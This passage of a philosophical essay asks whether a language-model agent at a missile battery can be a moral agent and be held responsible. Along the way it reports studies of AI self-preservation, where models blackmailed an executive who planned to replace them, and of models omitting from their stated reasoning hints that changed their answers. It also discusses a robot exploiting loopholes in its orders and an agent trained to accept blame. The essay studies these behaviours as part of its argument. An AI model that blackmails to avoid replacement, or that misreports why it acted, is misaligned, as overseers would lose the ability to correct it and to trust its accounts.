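The language-model agent might do much better. If the commander tells it that the aircraft is empty and that the enemy is steering it into a hospital, it will probably allow the launch. If he tells it the airline's name, its decision shouldn't change. But several results from 2025 suggest that language models respond to moral reasons less consistently than their explanations imply.

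Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several models moral dilemmas and found that most tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An agent with that habit would be dangerous at the missile battery. It would tend to answer "no" to both "Should the missile launch?" and "Should you veto the launch?", so whether it held fire could depend on which question the software used. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

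Other experiments concern whether a model acts on the reasons it recognises. In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported tests of 16 models in an invented company. In one test, a model with access to the company's emails learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead anyway. A person who did this would clearly be doing wrong knowingly, but a model's statement about ethics may have had no influence on what followed.

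Reading an agent's explanation isn't enough to find out why it acted, as another Anthropic experiment from 2025 shows. Researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked for cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only about 25 per cent of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent. Few of the questions were about ethics, and people also give false accounts of why they did things. Still, the agent's note about 180 passengers is weak evidence that it vetoed the launch because of them.

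A model may give good moral answers because it has seen similar ones in training, without any grasp of what makes them good. In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind called this the facsimile problem. They recommend testing models on cases unlikely to be in the training text, such as a man donating sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. The case superficially resembles incest, but the usual objections to incest don't apply. A model that condemns it as incest has probably matched words instead of weighing reasons.

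Such tests also have to distinguish a model that ignores a reason from one that never noticed it. When Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in Minab as a military target in Vals AI's test, it may not have recognised the building in the photograph as a school. The same mistake by a human analyst would not show that he didn't care about children. Researchers could distinguish the two failures by stating in words that the building is a school and asking again.

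These results fit partial and uneven moral sensitivity better than mere imitation or full moral competence. A system that only repeated familiar answers would do badly when the details changed, but current models often cope. However, their view of a killing can also depend on whether the question calls for a yes or a no, and a person who answered that way would not seem to have understood the question.

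### Acting for the right reasons

In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules that a computer could follow. They also argue that even if a weapon reliably did what a good soldier would do, there would still be something wrong with using it, because it would not act for the right reasons.

"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" compares an autonomous weapon to a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only enemy soldiers whom he may lawfully attack, but most people would still rather not have him in the army. The paper also imagines a soldier who is completely indifferent to the people he kills, and who is probably closer to a machine. It concludes that there is a moral reason against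 using autonomous weapons, though saving enough lives could outweigh it.

The comparison with the racist is weaker than it looks, because he is repugnant for having a terrible reason, and the battery has no reason at all. An artillery shell has none either, and nobody objects to it on that ground, since the soldiers who fire it supply the reasons. Purves and colleagues can answer that a shell doesn't select anyone, so it makes no choice that needs a reason. That makes the indifferent soldier the better comparison, but part of the unease about him is surely the fear that he will kill the wrong people when nobody is watching. Once the example guarantees that he won't, it is less obvious why he should still make us uneasy.

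Their question is more pressing for the language-model agent, because that agent cites the right reason. It may veto the launch because passengers would die, or because its training rewarded answers that human graders liked. The fact that it was trained with rewards doesn't settle which, since parents also use praise to teach children kindness, and some of those children become kind. A better test would separate approval from the passengers' safety. The commander could tell the agent that headquarters wants more launches and will reward them, while the evidence still shows an airliner. An agent that vetoed the launch across many such cases would be acting more like someone who cares about the passengers.

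*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* would exclude even this agent, because it argues that robots, as products of engineering, can't have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. People ordinarily excuse someone who was brainwashed for a similar reason. The agent's makers could retrain it to ignore passengers, and it would then defend doing so just as fluently.

If a child's upbringing doesn't stop her from becoming a moral agent, it is hard to say why being engineered should stop a machine. The best answer may be that a child can grow up to question what her parents taught her and keep the parts she endorses. If so, present systems fall short of moral agency because they can't revise their values in a way that is their own, not because somebody built them.

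### If a company can be an agent

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), approaches the question through companies and other organisations. He defines an agent as something that represents the world, has goals, and acts on both. A company represents its situation in forecasts and accounts, has targets, and acts through its staff. List doesn't think it has conscious experiences of its own. If a company can be an agent anyway, lacking a mind like ours doesn't prevent a machine from being one.

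A company's decisions can differ from those of its members, as an invented example shows. A committee of three officers may fire on an aircraft only if it is military, is attacking, and has no civilians near it. The committee votes on each condition separately.

| | Is it military? | Is it attacking? | Are there no civilians near it? | Would this officer fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
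| Second officer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes |

The committee decides to fire even though every officer thinks it shouldn't, so its decision isn't simply the decision of its members. Similarly, the classifier's output isn't a decision that any engineer made.

The battery may be an agent in this undemanding sense, but being responsible takes more. According to List's earlier work with Philip Pettit, a responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand the options and get the evidence to judge them, and control which option it takes. The battery can't judge anything as right or wrong. The language-model agent can at least produce such judgements, and it controls the veto, so whether it qualifies depends on how well its judgements fit the facts and guide what it does.

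The comparison has a weakness, because a company contains people and a machine does not. The officers could be horrified when they saw the result of their vote and refuse to fire, and any moral understanding the committee has comes from them. List can reply that his conditions concern what an agent can do, not what it consists of. But then the comparison supports at least as well the more modest conclusion that an army together with its software can be an agent. Johnson, who thinks designers, machines and users act together, could accept something close to that.

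Not everyone agrees that companies are moral agents, either. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, point out that on the standard view animals, robots and groups all lack moral responsibility. Someone who holds that view can reverse List's argument and say that machines fail to be moral agents for the same reason companies do. People who already blame an oil company for a spill, and not just its managers, will find this reversal harder to accept.

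### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | The battery that learns in use | The language-model agent | What could change the verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himma | No | Not unless it is conscious | Evidence of consciousness |
| Johnson | No, only part of what people do with it | The same | Probably nothing, since she sees no way to recognise freedom in a machine |
| Véliz | No | No | Evidence that it feels pleasure and pain |
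| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, at a level that hides how it learns | Yes, at a level that hides its notes | A different choice of level |
| Sullins | No | Probably | An explanation of its behaviour that needs no intentions |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | No | To some extent | Steadier or worse results in unfamiliar cases |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | No | Doubtful | Evidence that its stated reasons are its real ones |
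| List | An agent, but not a moral one | Possibly | Evidence about whether its moral judgements guide its actions |

Only Floridi and Sanders count the learning battery as a moral agent, and they don't claim that it is responsible for anything. The example therefore gives no reason to blame machines.

The disagreements about the language-model agent are harder to settle. Some are about facts, such as whether the passengers mentioned in its note had any influence on its veto, and researchers are making progress on these. Whether the agent feels anything is also a factual question, but there is no agreed way to find out. Other disagreements could remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If everyone accepted that the agent feels nothing but responds to moral reasons more reliably than most officers, Semler could still call it a moral agent and Véliz could not, because they disagree about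 whether understanding harm requires feeling.

### Which practices should include machines?

Behdadi and Munthe, in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), think philosophers have spent too long on this dispute, which they find conceptually confused and of little practical use. They propose asking how far to include machines in human practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents, rather than whether machines are such agents.

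This approach is useful because the answer can differ from one practice to another. An army might let the language-model agent veto launches but not order them, because the operator or commander can reconsider after a mistaken veto but not after a mistaken launch. A mistaken veto can still let a bomber through, so the army would have to compare the risks. It might also ask the agent for its reasons before each decision, if tests showed that the agent usually acts on the reasons it gives. Neither practice depends on whether the agent is conscious, but an apology from it to the victims' families would, because an apology is supposed to express remorse.

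Véliz finds the proposal unsatisfying. She says people ask whether machines are moral agents for practical reasons, because if they are not, someone else must take responsibility for what they do. She is right that the question of moral agency doesn't disappear. Anyone deciding whether a machine may apologise has to ask whether it can feel remorse, and anyone deciding whether to rely on its explanations has to ask whether they are true. But these questions are narrower than whether the machine is a moral agent. An army can test whether a machine's explanations are true, and it can decide who may order a launch without a theory of consciousness.

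## Could a machine be held responsible, and would that excuse the humans?

Suppose the language-model agent at the missile battery is a moral agent. It allows a launch it should have vetoed, and the missile destroys an airliner. People might then treat the agent as they would a human officer: blame it, punish it, demand its reasons, or try to make it compensate the victims' families.

### Can anyone punish a machine?

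Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if it makes sense to punish or reward it. People could restrain a robot, dock any wages it earned, send shocks through the electrodes with which it senses damage, or destroy it. Sparrow thinks this might satisfy a desire for revenge, but it would be punishment only if the robot suffered and its suffering mattered to people as human suffering does. If a victim's mother asked whether the robot had suffered enough, telling her that its gears were short of oil would not answer her. And if the robot later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had wronged it.

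Armies want robots partly so that fewer soldiers die. But Sparrow writes that a robot that could suffer in this way would itself be a soldier, and that people should care about its destruction as they care about a soldier's death.

Courts do fine companies, though, which presumably feel nothing. The most likely explanation is that a fine hurts the owners and worries the managers. Destroying the battery would hurt the army in a similar way, but the punishment would then fall on the army.

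*Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, accepts that a machine without feelings can't suffer, but argues that this matters little. Punishment has four functions: to stop an offender from doing more harm, to reform him, to deter, and to give him what he deserves. Switching a machine off stops it from doing more harm, and retraining reforms it. *Punishing Robots* argues that deterrence doesn't require feelings either, because a machine that pursues a goal will avoid whatever makes that goal harder to reach.

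In one of its examples, a robot has to clear a house of armed fighters, and its goal is for a human reviewer to declare the mission a success. According to its orders, there is a 90 per cent chance that the reviewer will declare the mission a failure if the robot kills any unarmed person. Suppose the robot has a 60 per cent chance of clearing the house without harming a bystander, but is certain to clear it if it throws a grenade that kills one. The grenade would cut its chance of a declared success from 60 per cent to 10, so the robot won't throw it.

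But the penalty is the same for one dead bystander as for ten, so once the robot has killed one, the threat no longer protects the others. The essay describes a similar fault in another order, which allows up to three civilian deaths. After clearing three rooms of a four-room house without harming anyone, the robot could throw grenades into the last room if only three civilians were in it. Commanders could write better orders, but then the robot's restraint would depend on how well they foresee such loopholes. According to the essay, the people who draft a robot's rules of engagement would be to blame if it used disproportionate force.

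Threatening a machine might also backfire. In the Anthropic experiment with an invented company, many models tried to blackmail the executive who planned to replace them. A machine with that tendency might hide its mistakes if threatened with shutdown.

This leaves the fourth function, giving offenders what they deserve. *Punishing Robots* argues that this carries little moral weight by itself, citing the immunity the Allies gave Emperor Hirohito after the Second World War for the sake of a lasting peace. But people can give up justice for peace and still value justice. The essay gives a fairly good reason to think that an army may use a machine nobody can punish if it saves enough lives. It doesn't show that retraining a machine holds it responsible, since engineers might also retrain Matthias's lifts after they strand someone, and nobody would call that a punishment.

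The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors, because criticism leads us to revise how we see situations in which we chose wrongly. Robots that are useful in social life, it argues, would need a "machine guilt" that does the same. On this view, blaming such a robot would have a point even if it felt no shame. But a spam filter also corrects itself when its user marks a mistake. Guilt is different because it involves recognizing that one has wronged somebody, and a robot could improve without recognizing that.

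Correcting the agent or making it suffer doesn't repair anything for the families. They might want an explanation or compensation. The agent can produce an explanation, but it has no money to pay them.

### When does an explanation count as an answer?

A language model can explain a launch within seconds, but to answer for it, the model would have to do more. The reasons it gives would have to be the ones that led to its decision. It would have to stand by its account under questioning, unless someone gave it a good reason to change it. And if it admitted a mistake, it would have to act differently next time.

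Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches how the model reached its output. They can't observe a model's real reasons directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the earlier experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 usually failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. He gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that anyone can download. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it 40 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

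A keyword search found such acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation may be that short answers leave out most of the notes. Either way, families who saw only the answer would often not learn what had influenced the model. The exact percentages are unreliable, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

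Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help others predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models to make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the answer to a slightly altered case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

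*score* = (*accuracy with explanation* − *accuracy without*) / (1 − *accuracy without*)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is the 9-point gain divided by the 30 points available, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations did contain information. A model's own explanation was also slightly more useful than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanation draws on some information about itself that other models lack. But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

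The average score was lowest, at 6 per cent, for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill. In one, the car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicts that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. An officer who made both choices would be asked to explain the inconsistency.

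It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so as to change their own verdict on it. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. That can't continue for long, since fewer than nine doublings would take a model from zero to 100 per cent. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models they tested.

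*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that models' explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. It also doubts the existing tests, partly because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. GPT-5.2's swerve could therefore be partly chance, though Mayne and colleagues estimated that such inconsistency explained only a minority of two other models' failures. An inquiry into the airliner could reasonably treat the agent's explanation as a lead and rerun the case many times with one fact changed, but it shouldn't treat the explanation as testimony.

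The agent would also have trouble standing by its account. Young cites research in which five leading assistants shifted towards whatever answer the user suggested. If the agent gave the families one explanation and a general another, it would have answered to neither. There may also be many copies of the agent. If the army deletes the copy that allowed the launch, another copy, like a press officer who wasn't there, can only reconstruct the decision from records.

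A model usually doesn't learn to act differently from a conversation unless someone retrains it or saves the lesson where it will read it again. The agent could promise the families never to repeat the mistake, but it would depend on the firm or the army to keep that promise, whereas the commander can move the battery away from the air route without such help.

### Whose machine is it, and whom does it resemble?

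The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people worry about responsibility gaps because they picture robots as acting alone. He accepts that a self-driving car is a kind of agent, since it pursues goals and follows rules. But people set its goals, watch what it does, and can stop or modify it. He therefore describes the car as collaborating with people who are in charge, and holds those people responsible for what it does.

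In one of Nyholm's examples, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult started and supervises it. Nyholm thinks a commander who sends out a military robot is in a similar position, and so are engineers who keep updating it to suit the commander. He thinks the hard question is which of these people is most responsible. To decide, he would ask who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works.

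In the airliner case, these questions point to different people. The commander can switch the agent off, the firm understands it best, and the operator it replaced might have observed it most closely if the army had kept her. This helps show what each of them has to explain. But the bank robbery comparison has the same weakness as the one with child soldiers, because sending out a well-tested machine need not be wrong in itself. Nyholm also limits his claim to machines that people can still control, and grants that one that escaped control could leave a real gap in responsibility.

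Some philosophers object that "collaboration" overstates the machine's role, since collaborators normally share an aim and know that they share it. They consider a robot simply a tool, for which its users are responsible as they are for other tools. The commander is responsible whether the robot is described as a collaborator or a tool.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that even courts have to judge people by appearances, because nobody can look into another person's mind. He therefore thinks that if a robot appeared to have free will and moral sense, we would be justified in treating it as "virtually" responsible, whatever went on inside it. Virtual blame and punishment would follow, and would require only that the robot appear to suffer. This would let people satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but Coeckelbergh doubts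 that a humane society should want that. In 2009 he thought that no robot yet looked like a moral agent, so users and designers should take the blame unless they could show that they were not responsible.

Suppose two batteries run the same software under the same orders, but one displays plain text while the other apologises in a trembling voice. On Nyholm's account the same people are responsible for both, but on Coeckelbergh's the second battery has a better claim to be virtually responsible. This is a serious weakness in Coeckelbergh's account, because the manufacturer chose the voice. When courts judge people by their behaviour, they treat it as evidence, and they change their verdict if a confession proves false. Remorse that a manufacturer designed is poor evidence of anything. It could also work in the manufacturer's favour, since people in Joo's experiments blamed an AI more when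 it seemed human.

### Would legal personhood help the victims?

In law, a person is anything that can have rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, and so is the Whanganui River in New Zealand. A legal person need not have a mind or every right a human has. Lawmakers could therefore make a machine a legal person just so that it can owe money.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The attraction is that victims would know whom to sue. The airliner families would claim against the battery, which would hold a fund or an insurance policy, without having to find out whether the firm, the procurement office or the commander was at fault.

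The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected later that year that such a person could shield the people behind it from liability. They give the example of the International Tin Council, through which a group of states controlled the price of tin. It borrowed heavily and ran out of money when the price collapsed in 1985. The creditors tried to sue the states, but the British courts held that only the council owed the debts. The states later paid part of the money in a settlement. Courts can sometimes hold a legal person's creators liable, but they rarely do.

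The same could happen to the families. Suppose the firm gives each battery $10 million and the law makes the battery alone liable. If 180 people die and each family has a claim of $1 million, each would receive about $55,000. If the battery were not a legal person, they could sue the firm for the rest. The battery's fund might also be empty by the time they sued, and a court couldn't imprison the battery instead.

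Lawmakers could remove most of this danger by requiring enough insurance to cover every claim. But they can require insurance without making the machine a person, as Britain does for self-driving cars. Personhood would add only a limit on what the firm could lose.

The case for holding a machine responsible is stronger when no human is left to answer for it, for instance if an AI agent kept trading with its own funds after its owner had died. Even then, anyone it harmed would mainly need access to those funds. Courts in many countries already let creditors claim against a ship and have it sold, and they could treat the agent's funds the same way.

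Lawmakers have mostly rejected legal personhood for AI. In 2020 the European Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and the environment, and Utah followed in 2024. These laws prevent people from shifting legal responsibility to a machine, but they don't establish which person is liable.

### Would a guilty machine excuse anyone?

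In March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley said he had acted on the orders of his captain, Ernest Medina. A court martial convicted Calley of murder in 1971, and another acquitted Medina, who denied giving such an order. If Medina had given it, Calley would still have been guilty. Medina would have been guilty too, and Calley's guilt would not have halved his.

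Employers are in the same position. If a haulage firm sends out a driver it knows drinks at work, and he kills a cyclist, he is to blame for drinking and his managers are to blame for giving him the lorry, even if they then sack him. Suppose the agent at the battery relied too heavily on the classifier, and the commander had seen the agent do this in simulations. Even if the agent is guilty, the commander is just as much at fault as if the agent were a mere tool.

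A commander has an excuse if trusted soldiers commit a massacre he had no reason to expect, and he might claim the same excuse if a machine with an excellent record did so. But then the evidence that the machine was reliable is what excuses him. A lorry driver has the same kind of excuse when well-maintained brakes fail without warning, even though brakes are not moral agents.

The agent differs from soldiers and employees in ways that mostly make the humans more responsible. An army takes recruits whose families, schools and own choices have already shaped their characters. The firm chose how to train the agent, and could put it through 10,000 simulated evenings beside an air route before selling it, which no army could do with a lieutenant. If the firm copied the agent to 50 batteries, it also copied any flaw in the agent's judgement. This makes the firm more responsible for the agent's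 character than an army is for a soldier's.

A soldier also has a strong reason not to take the blame for others. Calley faced prison, so he accused his captain in court. The agent may have nothing to lose, and the firm that might be at fault can train it to accept the blame. Investigators would therefore need to question a copy that the firm had not altered since the launch.
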